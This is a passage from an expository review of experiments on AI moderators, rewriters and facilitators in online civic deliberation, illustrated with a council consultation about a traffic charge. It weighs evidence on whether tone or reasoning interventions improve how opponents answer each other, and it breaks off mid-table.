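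D'Alonzo and colleagues take the comment counts as a sign that humility need not reduce engagement. The counts are encouraging but imprecise. People without nudges wrote about seven comments, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the nudges' effect runs from roughly 0.7 fewer comments to 0.5 more, so a drop of a tenth remains possible. Four comments were compulsory, and the researchers added this analysis after registering their plan. Of the 513 people enrolled, the analysis included only the 355 who finished, passed the attention checks and wrote enough comments, so anyone who quit because a nudge irritated them would not have lowered the average.

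### Is civility only a minimum?

D'Alonzo and colleagues call civility a minimum requirement because people can stay civil while leaving an injustice in place, either by avoiding a difficult subject such as racism or by toning down appropriate anger. Humility, by contrast, requires engaging with other views.

The courteous comment telling tenants on benefits to sit out the consultation shows they are right that politeness isn't enough. But their own measure doesn't always require more. GPT-4.1's instructions described the first humble label as stating a conviction in the first person, without contempt. "With great respect to the council, I hope it will think again" would probably pass. The polite comment about the first bus and the hospital's early shift gives a reason but has no "I", so the program would probably call it neutral and hold it back. A moderator that judged reasoning would pass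 the comment about the bus and hold back the one addressed to the council.

This example is not unusual, since the label for acknowledging personal beliefs made up 54 of the 91 humble labels in the coders' final set. The researchers also dropped a label for unsupported claims because they found it too subjective and thought it was hard to support everything in a fast-moving debate. That choice is sensible for a study of humility, but it means a higher score is not evidence of better reasons.

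The measure also depends partly on tone. Condescension and polarising language are two of the three signs of arrogance, so "you clowns" would probably count against the rude comment about the buses. Civility is a minimum requirement partly because the codebook makes it one. But the codebook also captures more than rudeness. A classifier built on Perspective API's scores for qualities such as insult, respect and curiosity had an F1 of 0.23 on arrogant posts, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.56.

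To test the claim about civility properly, researchers could measure rudeness separately, nudge only people whose drafts were already civil, and see whether the discussion that followed improved. They could also check whether the nudged posts still expressed the writers' actual confidence. If a resident knows from the timetable when the first bus arrives, and a program persuades her to add "I may be wrong about this", she sounds humbler but misstates how sure she is, which makes the disagreement less honest. D'Alonzo and colleagues accept that strong convictions are not in themselves a fault, but their program questioned plain neutral statements as well as dismissive ones. They also mention a possible objection that making humble people humbler could leave more room for extreme voices.

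### Better thinking or better wording?

Nudges made people's posts humbler but did not change how they rated their own humility. D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that people may notice a change in themselves only later, or may not see how they treat bots as good evidence of what they are like. A simpler explanation is that participants posted GPT-4.1's wording. The program held back and rewrote drafts using the same codebook that the researchers used to score the results, so a writer could raise her score by accepting a rewrite without thinking about it.

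The classifier's mistakes could exaggerate the effect in the same way. The researchers believe their estimate is conservative because the classifier mostly erred towards neutral. That would be true if the errors were equally common in both groups, but GPT-4.1 may recognise humility more easily in its own wording. Suppose 50 of 100 drafts are humble and GPT-4.1 misses 20 of them. If those 20 writers accept rewrites that it recognises as humble, the average score rises by 0.20, although nobody has become humbler.

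A longer conversation may do more than a rewrite. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a structured conversation with a language model changed people's general humility, which many researchers had considered hard to shift. (Experiments with Socratic dialogue address a similar possibility for political reasoning.)

When an AI supplies the words, it may also change what people argue. *DOCKET* (2026) compared real comments on proposed US regulations with comments that GPT-5-mini wrote. Only 5.1 percent of the model's claims opposed a provision outright, against 30.4 percent of the human ones. Arguments about what is right or fair made up 4.5 percent of the model's claims and 26.6 percent of the human ones, and arguments from experience made up 0.8 percent of the model's and 5.8 percent of the human ones. The model tended instead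 to suggest modifications on procedural grounds. It was writing from scratch, so a program that starts from a resident's draft might stay closer to her meaning. But if that program also shifted towards procedural suggestions, it could turn the cleaner's account of walking to work in the dark into a request for a clearer exemption process.

Evidence from Reddit points to a related risk. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* finds that comments likely to involve AI shift from the writer's usual position towards the stance of the post they answer. Readers may take this for reciprocity even if the writer hasn't changed her mind. The finding doesn't prove that AI caused the shift, because it relies on estimates of which comments involved AI, and people may choose to use AI for some kinds of reply more than others.

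Feedback can also help people who do the revising themselves. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 university students, in which teaching assistants could review, adopt and edit AI suggestions before giving feedback on essays. Students who got this feedback produced better revisions than students who got feedback from humans alone. Because the students were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison among people who chose to use the advice. But the students had a course to pass, and the assistants had detailed marking criteria. A resident objecting to a five-pound charge has no such criteria and little reason to write a second draft.

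More revision doesn't guarantee a better text, either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who received objective feedback added about 15 words on average, while those who received mildly flattering feedback added about 7. After accounting for the first drafts, the researchers found no detectable difference in the quality of the final texts. Writing improved under all four styles of feedback, by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point scale. No group went without AI feedback, so a second attempt alone might explain part of that gain.

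Better wording can be useful even if it doesn't reflect better thinking. A resident who struggles with written English may have an excellent reason and need help only to express it. The council would still learn something true, as long as the reason was her own. To find out whether the prompts also improved residents' thinking, the council would need to see how well residents reason without them.

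The council could randomly assign residents to see no prompt, the question "What would the charge change for you?", or the same question with a drafted answer. A month later, everyone would comment on a different proposal without help, and human coders who didn't know which group each resident was in would score the reasons. If the drafted answers improved only the first comments, they probably helped with wording alone. If residents who had seen only the question wrote better reasons a month later, the question probably taught them something. The council could also raise an objection to each resident's posted reason and ask her to answer it without help, since it is hard to defend a reason someone else made up.

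D'Alonzo and colleagues saved the drafts as well as the posts, so they could begin by comparing later drafts as they stood before GPT-4.1 suggested any changes. If people who had already received nudges wrote humbler drafts than people who hadn't, the nudged group had learned something from them, though perhaps only which phrases would get past the program.

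## Can an AI get opponents to answer each other?

A resident can improve her own comment without reading anyone else's, but answering an argument takes at least two people. On the council's page, no opponent of the charge has yet answered the supporter's point about traffic outside the school. An AI facilitator could raise arguments itself, show residents what the other side wrote, manage who speaks, or draft a statement that both sides might accept. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in small groups of strangers who talked for a few minutes.

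### Raising a missing argument

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a program called ArgumentBot in group chats about using AI in healthcare. They first surveyed 66 experts from European politics, academia and civil society, and turned the answers into a list of arguments with a short explanation of each. The bot, which ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, then intervened two, five and eight minutes into each ten-minute chat. Each time, it went through three steps:

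1. It compared the chat so far with the list and noted which arguments had come up.
2. It picked one of the missing arguments at random.
3. It posted "Have you considered" followed by the argument and its explanation.

The bot asked in one message whether the group had considered reliability, and added that human limitations don't affect AI's performance, but it never asked anyone to reply.

Vuk and her colleagues ran two preregistered trials in the UK, with 1,786 people in July 2024 and 2,611 in December 2024. They randomly assigned groups of four or five to chat without the bot or with one of several versions of it. The table shows the average number of different arguments a group's members mentioned, not counting the bot's messages.

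| Name shown in the chat | July 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | 16.6 |

The bot worked more reliably as a moderator. When it posed as an ordinary participant, it significantly increased the number of arguments each person mentioned in July, but it did not do so in December.

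Disclosing that the moderator was an AI made no significant difference. The gain over groups without a bot was smaller with the AI label (1.2 arguments) than without it (2.0), so disclosure may still weaken the effect. But the labelled AI moderator did significantly better than no bot, which matters more to a council that wouldn't want to pass its program off as a person.

The bot supplied three arguments per chat, so the whole gain could have come from people repeating them. Vuk and colleagues counted an argument whether a participant introduced it or responded to it. In one chat, the bot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms. A participant agreed and said AI could take over some of a nurse's work, and another asked whether nurses would lose their jobs. In a different chat, the bot raised the difficulty of fitting AI into existing health systems, and the next people to write continued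 their own conversation.

ArgumentBot also looks for arguments that nobody has mentioned, rather than arguments that nobody has answered. Because the supporter has already mentioned the school, the bot would cross it off the list and perhaps ask about air pollution instead. A group could mention 17 arguments without anybody answering one. To improve reciprocity, the council's program would need to track which arguments the other side had replied to.

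The bot did not make participation more balanced. In December, participants in every group with a bot gave lower ratings for equal opportunity to contribute, and in most of these groups they also found the discussion less representative. Vuk and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen arguments often interrupted the conversation, in a chat that many already found too short. Such interruptions might bother people less on a comment page that stays open for weeks.

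### Showing people an opposing comment

A program can show people what their opponents wrote instead of writing arguments itself. In *Supporting Online Discussions*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) added this feature to adhocracy+, an open-source platform for public participation. Participants first said which side they were on. A version of the language model BERT sorted comments into for and against, and a pop-up showed each participant a comment from the other side with an invitation to reply.

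In a July 2024 field experiment, 1,356 people in Germany spent ten days discussing whether to legalise active euthanasia or restrict alcohol sales. Some participants saw opposing comments in the pop-up, some saw random comments, and some had no pop-up.

| | Opposing comment | Random comment | No pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per person | 12.7 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Perceived reciprocity, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 5.41 | 4.97 |

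Both pop-ups significantly increased the number of comments and the impression that people were responding to each other. Neither made participants feel that the platform was restricting their freedom. But showing opposing comments did not work significantly better than showing random ones in the main analysis, so the invitation to reply may have mattered more than the choice of comment.

The classifier's mistakes may have hidden some of the benefit of choosing opponents' comments to suggest. It sorted only 74 percent of comments correctly in a standard test. If both sides had written equally often and the classifier had been about that accurate on each, about 74 percent of its suggestions would have come from real opponents, compared with 50 percent of random suggestions. A current model would probably sort comments better and allow a stronger test.

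The reciprocity scores also came from participants' impressions, and the researchers were still analysing the actual comments when they published. Someone who answers "nonsense" has responded to an opponent without dealing with the argument. Still, the council could try the idea inexpensively by showing an opponent of the charge the comment about the school with an empty reply box underneath.

Other participants in the experiment saw three "top comments", which a program had chosen by combining 20 measures of quality, including justification, references to other users and sarcasm. A comparison group saw three random comments with the same label. Neither version changed how much people wrote or how civil and rational they found the discussion. Early analysis of the comments suggested that the labels improved the debate about euthanasia, but it didn't seem to matter whether the labelled comments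 were chosen by the program or at random.

### Sharing facts and weighing them

A facilitator can also get more people to share what they know, though the rest of the group may ignore it. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2026) tested this with a "hidden profile" task, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling its members' information. They put 1,475 people in the US into 281 groups, with five decision makers each, and gave them ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

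There were ten facts about each city. If each favourable fact counts as 1 and each unfavourable one as -1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only a selection of the facts, in which Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so everyone began with a reason to prefer Myloria, although Eldoron was the best choice.

The researchers randomly assigned each group no help, a single message encouraging members to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

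| | No help | Message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help, and more than groups with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed particular members in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators. But the extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. The differences in the last two rows of the table are not statistically significant, and at least 40 percent of the groups with GPT-4o chose another city even though the facts they had shared favoured Eldoron.

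A group's decision was more closely related to what it said about Myloria than to what it said about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues think people may have kept focusing on the city that had looked best to them at the start. Similarly, on the council's page, a facilitator might get the cleaner to explain that there is no bus at six in the morning, but supporters of the charge might give this little weight because they had already made up their minds.

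The scoring is only a benchmark, since a group could reasonably care more about weather than about tourism. A political dispute also involves conflicting interests and values, so it may have no equivalent of Eldoron. But the experiment gives the council a reason to have its facilitator do more than collect information. After listing the pros and cons, the facilitator could ask each side which of the other side's points it found hardest to answer.

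### Managing who speaks

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform mostly manages who speaks and leaves the arguments to the participants. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how groups of ideally 8 to 15 people meet on the platform by video. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue visible to the whole group and normally gets 45 seconds. Other participants can interrupt for up to 15 seconds.

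A participant who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which sometimes mentions the argument the group has discussed least. Privacy may spare people some embarrassment. GPT-4o named quiet members in front of the group, and one told Alsobay and colleagues that this felt like being singled out.

The software also flags possible abuse to human supervisors, who decide what to do. Participants vote on when to move to the next topic, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus. If an event includes questions to experts, each group ends by choosing two for the experts to answer.

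More than 30,000 people took part in discussions on the platform between 2018 and 2025. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a 2021 event in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 104 small groups. Their views changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions, without any pressure to agree. They had also read balanced briefing materials and heard from experts, so the small-group discussions may not account for all of the change.

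A Finnish trial in 2023 provides the best comparison with human moderators. Researchers randomly assigned members of a Citizens' Parliament to either the automated Stanford platform, a video call with a human moderator, or an in-person meeting with a human moderator. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, published by one of the organisers, that opinions on drug and fuel policy moved in the same direction in all three. The automated discussions were also considerably cheaper. Gelauff and colleagues report that a later audio-only trial in Nepal mostly supports the Finnish findings.

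These results suggest that software can replace a human moderator without much effect on how opinions change. They are weaker evidence about reciprocity, because the same information from experts could have moved opinions in every setting, even if people rarely answered each other. The queue might even make it harder for people to answer each other. If six people are already waiting, someone who wants to answer the current speaker could wait four and a half minutes, and by then the group may be discussing something else.

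The council's page doesn't need a queue because residents can write at the same time. Private prompts would be more useful there. They could point a resident to an argument from the other side that no one has replied to yet, instead of the least-discussed argument.

### Drafting common ground

An AI can also write a statement for the whole group. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced, is the best-known example. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

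1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the program uses to produce a new set.

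The 2024 study's 5,734 participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and just over 56 percent preferred them. Groups were also less divided on the issue afterward. The researchers replicated the findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that this assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that a real one normally has, and that each question took about 15 minutes.

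The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers can change the weighting by changing how the program combines the rankings. The rules explored in an earlier version ranged from counting everyone equally to considering only the person who most disliked a statement.

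But the participants never had to answer each other. They wrote an opinion and then criticised a statement, and the program related one person's argument to another's. Suppose an opponent of the charge complains that the draft leaves out shift workers. The next draft may mention them, but the supporter never has to explain why the traffic outside the school matters more than the cleaners' journey to work.

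"Dynamic Deliberation", a method from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, combines drafting with conversation. In the version in the lab's working paper, *Beyond Moderation*, people discuss an issue in rounds. Between rounds, an AI drafts consensus statements for them to vote on and proposes focal points for the next round. *Beyond Moderation* reports that the method led to more nuanced conversations and outcomes, which participants preferred, and that the effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. Its abstract does not give effect sizes, so the results are hard to compare with those of the other experiments.

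The method is part of an open-source platform that Pei, Enríquez and colleagues designed for structured public discussion (*DELIBERATION.IO*, 2025). Washington, D.C. used the platform in July 2025 for a public session on AI in government, according to The Stanford Daily (*HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, 2025). The session was a pilot rather than a controlled test of the focal points.

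A well-chosen focal point could help opponents answer each other. For example, asking "Would the charge still reduce traffic outside the school if drivers paid nothing before eight?" makes each side consider the other's main argument. But the focal points in *Beyond Moderation* are meant to refine and extend areas of emerging consensus. A program with that aim might avoid mentioning the school and ask residents to build on their shared dislike of the proposed cameras.

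### What a consensus can hide

Several critics object to treating agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's 2025 argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views through discussion. Volpe adds that Habermas did not want deliberation structured around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that whoever decides what the system should optimise, and how it should combine opinions, has already decided what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the Habermas Machine, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

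An invented vote makes the problem concrete. Five residents rank three draft statements about the charge:

- **A.** "The council should introduce the charge."
- **B.** "The council should reduce traffic outside the school in a way that is fair to people who have to drive."
- **C.** "The council should scrap the charge."

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
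| Two supporters | A | B | C |
| Two opponents | C | B | A |
| One undecided resident | B | A | C |

Statement B beats A by three votes to two, because the opponents and the undecided resident prefer it. It also beats C by three to two, because the supporters and the undecided resident prefer it. The Schulze method, one way the Habermas Machine can combine rankings, would therefore choose B. All five residents might sincerely accept B, but it doesn't mention the charge, which two of them support and two oppose. A councillor who read only the winning statement could conclude that the town had settled its dispute.

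This example exaggerates the danger in some respects. Real participants can criticise a vague draft, and in the 2024 study people's views on the question itself moved closer together, which vague wording alone would not explain. The council should still publish more than the winning statement. It could report that residents were split evenly on the charge, and have the program write a second statement setting out the arguments still in dispute. Residents would vote on whether this statement described their side fairly.

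A facilitator can also influence what people agree on without increasing how much they agree. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had people divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In the larger of two studies, run in November 2025, 675 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions about three charities at a time. The closer a group's members came to agreement, the more their choices counted towards the final payout.

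Each group had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which summarised the discussion in one and followed a set of principles for spotting common failures of discussion in the other. With the principles, it most often stepped in when people agreed too early, gave no reasons, or reasoned without referring to anyone else. It therefore worked much like the council's reasoning moderator, but it also tried to get people to respond to each other.

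Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. The typical group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its discussion, which left little room for improvement. Participation didn't become more equal either, although many people who preferred a facilitator said it had made the discussion more inclusive. Participants used words such as "because" and "therefore" at similar rates under all three conditions. This is a crude measure of reasoning, but it shows no sign that asking for reasons produced more of them.

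The facilitators did change where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. In the transcripts, the facilitators often appear to have repeated one person's unusual proposal, which may have made it seem more legitimate or given the others a number to start from. In the town's debate, a program that kept summarising one resident's suggestion of a two-pound charge could draw the group towards two pounds even if nobody argued for it.

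Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but both shifts were significant at the 0.1 percent level and would survive a standard correction for testing nine charities with two facilitators. Nobody can say which division of the money was right, but a facilitator that claims to be neutral shouldn't influence the division by choosing which proposals to repeat. The council could reduce the risk by having its program list every proposal in a random order.

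The facilitator's own messages can also crowd out the discussion. In Parisi and colleagues' smaller study, with 204 people and only brief instructions for the AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each wrote roughly five times as many words as the three humans in a group combined, and Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote nearly twice as many as the humans. Reading those messages leaves people less time to answer each other, especially in a five-minute discussion.

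Premature consensus, in which a group agrees before it has examined the reasons, can also happen without an AI. In 254 of the 281 groups that chose a host city, every member reported the same group decision, yet only about a quarter of all the groups chose Eldoron. Some members may have had private doubts, but a clear decision was still poor evidence that the group had weighed what its members knew.

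*Consensus or Diversity?* compares an AI that looks for common ground with one that introduces underrepresented perspectives, in group discussions of two polarising climate policies in the Netherlands. The council could run a similar comparison on its own page to study the effect of aiming for agreement, adding a third group of residents who saw only an unanswered comment from the other side and a reply box. Human coders would check whether the replies to the supporter dealt with the traffic outside the school or merely mentioned it. The council would also ask residents privately, before and after, whether they wanted the charge and how strongly they felt. If the public comments grew more agreeable while the private answers stayed the same, the program would have made the disagreement harder to see.

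## What happens when tone and reasoning are tested side by side?

Most experiments so far have judged interventions on tone by how people felt or behaved, and interventions on reasoning by what people wrote. So a council can't weigh the 4-point rise in conversation quality that Argyle and colleagues got from rewording against the quarter-step rise in humility that D'Alonzo and colleagues got from nudges. To compare the two approaches, researchers need to vary tone and reasoning in the same experiment and measure the same outcome for both. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues came closest to this.

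### Four changes to one message

Between 17 July and 27 August 2023, the researchers asked supporters of the main parties in the US and the UK to write a social media post about a political issue that mattered to them, with their reasons. GPT-4 then wrote a reply from a fictitious user who disagreed. The reply had four parts, and the researchers randomly chose which version of each part a participant saw. The table uses invented wording to show how the versions might look to a supporter of the town's charge. The last column gives the effect of the first version, compared with the second, on the chance that the participant wrote a high-quality answer.

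| Part | First version | Second version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "With respect, I strongly disagree." | "Utter nonsense." | +9 points |
| Justification | "The first bus arrives half an hour after the hospital's early shift starts." | "It makes me so angry that people believe this." | +6 points |
| Compromise | "I'm open to talking about it further." | "I can't see us ever agreeing on this." | +5 points |
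| Party | "You're wrong about the charge." | "As a Conservative, I think you're wrong about the charge." | +4 to 5 points |

The party could be the participant's own or the opposing one, which made 24 combinations. GPT-4 wrote each part from a separate prompt, so a request for sarcasm couldn't also weaken the evidence.

Three people coded the 3,303 answers. They counted an answer as high quality if it contained no disrespect or partisan attack and either gave a reason clearly linked to the position or showed willingness to compromise. They agreed well about justification (0.83, where 1 is perfect), much better than coders did in the studies of the Discourse Quality Index described earlier. Having fewer levels to choose between probably helped.

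If the four effects don't depend on each other, they can simply be added. A message with the worse version of every part drew a high-quality answer an estimated 24 percent of the time, and a message with the better version of every part 47 percent. That is a gain of 23 points, or nearly double. (The effects in the table add up to 24 or 25, and rounding could account for the difference.)

Relatively few people saw either of those exact combinations. Among the 148 who got the worse version of everything, 29 percent wrote a high-quality answer, compared with 47 percent of the 151 who got the better version of everything. The difference is 18 points, and the second rate is about 1.6 times the first. Because the groups are small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 29 points, so the two estimates are compatible. The first estimate is more precise because it draws on all 3,303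 participants, but it relies on the effects being independent. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues tested this and found no sign that combining the parts changed their effects.

Tone had the largest effect, but only by three points over evidence. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so the difference is too small to reliably rank tone above evidence. Even when the opponent did everything right, more than half of the participants did not write a high-quality answer.

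### What counts as a better answer

The measure favours tone because an answer had to be respectful to count as high quality, so a polite message could raise the score just by attracting fewer insults. Suppose 100 people get a polite message and 100 get a rude one, and 40 in each group answer with a clearly linked reason. If 4 of those 40 answers are rude in the first group and 12 in the second, then 36 and 28 count as high quality, a gap of eight percentage points with no difference in reasoning.

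The definition also gives odd results for some of the town's comments. The rude comment about the hospital's early shift would fail because it includes "you clowns", while "I could live with a smaller charge" would pass even though it gives no reason.

The researchers avoided part of this problem by also analysing each quality separately. Respectful messages drew more respectful answers, and messages with evidence drew more answers with reasons. Evidence also reduced disrespect in the answers. Openness to compromise did too, and it made people more likely to give at least some reason. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues do not report that a respectful tone led to better-justified answers.

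This comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of tone. The message without evidence expressed anger, frustration or sadness and gave no argument, so replacing it with evidence made it less emotional and also added a reason. Either change could have made the answers more polite. The result is therefore only tentative support for the idea that a moderator who intervenes on reasoning might also improve manners. The researchers deliberately left out a neutral message such as "I disagree" because it would have given people too little to respond to. They suggest comparing evidence with appeals to fairness, which would be a harder test, since "it's wrong to charge the lowest-paid people on the site" is a reason too.

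In an exploratory analysis, evidence improved the answers by a similar amount whether the message was respectful or disrespectful. So the supporter of the charge would probably give a better answer to the rude comment about the buses than to "Scrap the charge, you clowns" by itself. If a moderator deleted the comment about the buses, the page would lose that answer as well as the timetable.

Participants still thought that disrespectful opponents made weaker arguments and knew less about politics, whatever else the message contained. They thought that opponents who gave evidence made stronger arguments, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. A resident who wants the council to take the bus timetable seriously therefore has a reason of her own to accept a rewording, and a moderator could tell her so without scolding her.

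Both evidence and respect also made participants more open to other viewpoints. Openness was measured by asking participants whether there were valid reasons to disagree on the issue, and whether people who disagreed were unintelligent or didn't know what they were talking about. But no version of the message changed participants' positions, how certain they were, or whether they clicked a link to learn more. This is a good result for honest disagreement, because people argued better and thought better of their opponents while keeping their own views. They had chosen issues they cared about, though, and might have changed their positions more on an issue that mattered less to them, such as parking.

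### From an opponent's message to a moderator's intervention

The experiment shows how people respond to a more respectful or better-supported opponent, and none of these messages came from a moderator. It therefore estimates what a moderator would gain after changing what someone wrote, which most moderators succeed in doing only some of the time.

The earlier results allow a rough estimate of the effect of moderating tone. Only about 8 in 100 of Twitter's prompts produced a milder reply, so even if each of those replies brought the full nine-point benefit, the answers would improve by less than one point on average. If an AI offered rewordings of rude comments and writers accepted two thirds of them, as they did with GPT-3's suggestions, the gain would be about six points. The six-point effect of evidence can't be turned into a similar estimate for the reasoning moderator, because there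 is no comparable figure for how often a request for evidence produces any.

A visible moderator may also provoke reactions. Participants in this experiment thought a stranger had chosen to be polite. Readers who know that a program softened a comment may give its author less credit. The experiment stopped after one exchange, and Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues point out that good or bad habits might spread over a longer discussion.

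### Questions about reasons and questions about feelings

A trial on deliberation.io, an open-source platform that Washington, D.C. has used, tested the interventions themselves. Braley and colleagues registered the plan, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025), in February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups to debate whether Americans with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. According to the public registration, three of the groups would use a large language model, but the registration doesn't identify which one.

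| Group | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an AI's open questions about their argument. The AI gave no answers or opinions. |
| Emotion regulation | Talked with an AI about their feelings on the issue and tried techniques such as seeing it from a neutral perspective. |
| Reflective writing | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI. |
| Grammar correction | Got help from an AI with grammar, spelling and clearer phrasing, but not with content. |
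| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load. |

Some people in each group could also earn money for a thoughtful argument, either a $1 bonus or a one-in-ten chance of $10.

Many comparisons of tone and reasoning are unreliable because the two interventions differ in strength. In this design, the Socratic dialogue and the emotion regulation are about equally strong, since both are short conversations with an AI, and they differ mainly in what the AI asks about. The other groups help to rule out simpler explanations. For example, if Socratic dialogue worked only because people stopped to write something down, reflective writing should work equally well.

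Emotion regulation differs from tone moderation, however, because it prompts a person to notice her anger and perhaps reconsider it, while a tone moderator judges only what she posts. The cleaner's defender could calm down and still write "a rotten way to treat the cleaners", or stay furious and write something courteous. The grammar program is a little closer to rewording, but it was meant to make the writing clearer, which could still leave an insult in place.

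Enríquez, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, reported the results in an October 2025 working paper, *Beyond argumentation*, which covers this trial and a second one, with 5,000 participants in total. In the first, Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than reflective writing, emotion regulation or grammar correction did. Helping people with their feelings was therefore not a substitute for asking about their reasons, at least for changing positions.

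The second trial covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID, and compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines, which is harder to dismiss as politeness than a survey answer is. The effect was largest for abortion, where Democrats and Republicans had agreed most at the start.

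When people answer the same question twice, extreme answers often drift towards the middle because some of the first answers were careless or exaggerated. With random assignment, this drift should be about equal in every group, so it shouldn't explain differences between groups.

Enríquez's analysis of the conversations suggests that people moderated their positions because they gave more thought to other perspectives and, more surprisingly, that their arguments did not improve. The researchers had planned to score each main comment from 0 to 6 for clarity, coherence and depth. With 300 people in each group, the first trial could reliably detect a difference of about half a point between two groups, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. Still, the result is discouraging if the council is installing Socratic prompts to get better arguments.

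A month later, the effects had lasted only in some respects and had barely spread to issues the conversations hadn't covered. Anything participants had learned was mostly about guns or abortion rather than a general habit of questioning themselves.

### Reflecting before meeting an opponent

A newer trial did find better discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, published in October 2026, had 1,173 Americans in groups of three discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by the police. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes talking with Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Its questions prompted them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others worked through similar questions alone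 in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

The groups that had talked with the AI then scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video groups and 0.27 compared with the groups that had reflected in writing without AI. The second difference means that an average AI group would score higher than about 61 percent of the writing groups. The benefit came mainly from groups with people on both sides.

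Three of the seven scores in the total measure respect, so better treatment of opponents could raise the total without better reasoning, as with Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' measure. The researchers think fuller justifications, more respect for counterarguments and more effort to find consensus may all have contributed. Gemma 4 also scored the discussions, but it had written none of the messages. The researchers checked its scores against those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and against human judgements of 108 messages.

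The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Enríquez used a Socratic program to prompt people to argue for their own side, and he analysed what they wrote to it. The other researchers used Gemma 4 to ask people directly about the other side, and they judged what people then wrote to real opponents. Thinking about an opponent's reasons may do little to improve the case a person already makes, but it may improve her replies to other people's arguments quite a lot. On the council's page, asking an opponent of the charge "Why might a parent at the school want this charge?" might be more useful just before she replies to the supporter than when she writes her first comment.

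### Arguing back, bluntly or receptively

In the two chatbot experiments mentioned earlier, from *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) varied the AI's manner while keeping its case the same. They ran the experiments on 29 to 31 January and 19 February 2025, using GPT-4o-mini. Each participant discussed whichever of four issues (Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns or energy) they held the most extreme view on, and had to send at least six messages.

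One version of the chatbot argued bluntly against the participant. Another also argued against the participant, but in receptive language, hedging its claims and acknowledging what the participant had said. A third was also receptive and added active listening, mainly by asking questions. People in a control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters. The second experiment left out the receptive version without active listening.

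The table combines both experiments and gives differences in standard deviations. Feelings are how warmly participants rated people who disagreed with them.

| | Listening chatbot compared with control | Blunt chatbot compared with control | Listening compared with blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less extreme position | 0.27 | 0.28 | No significant difference |
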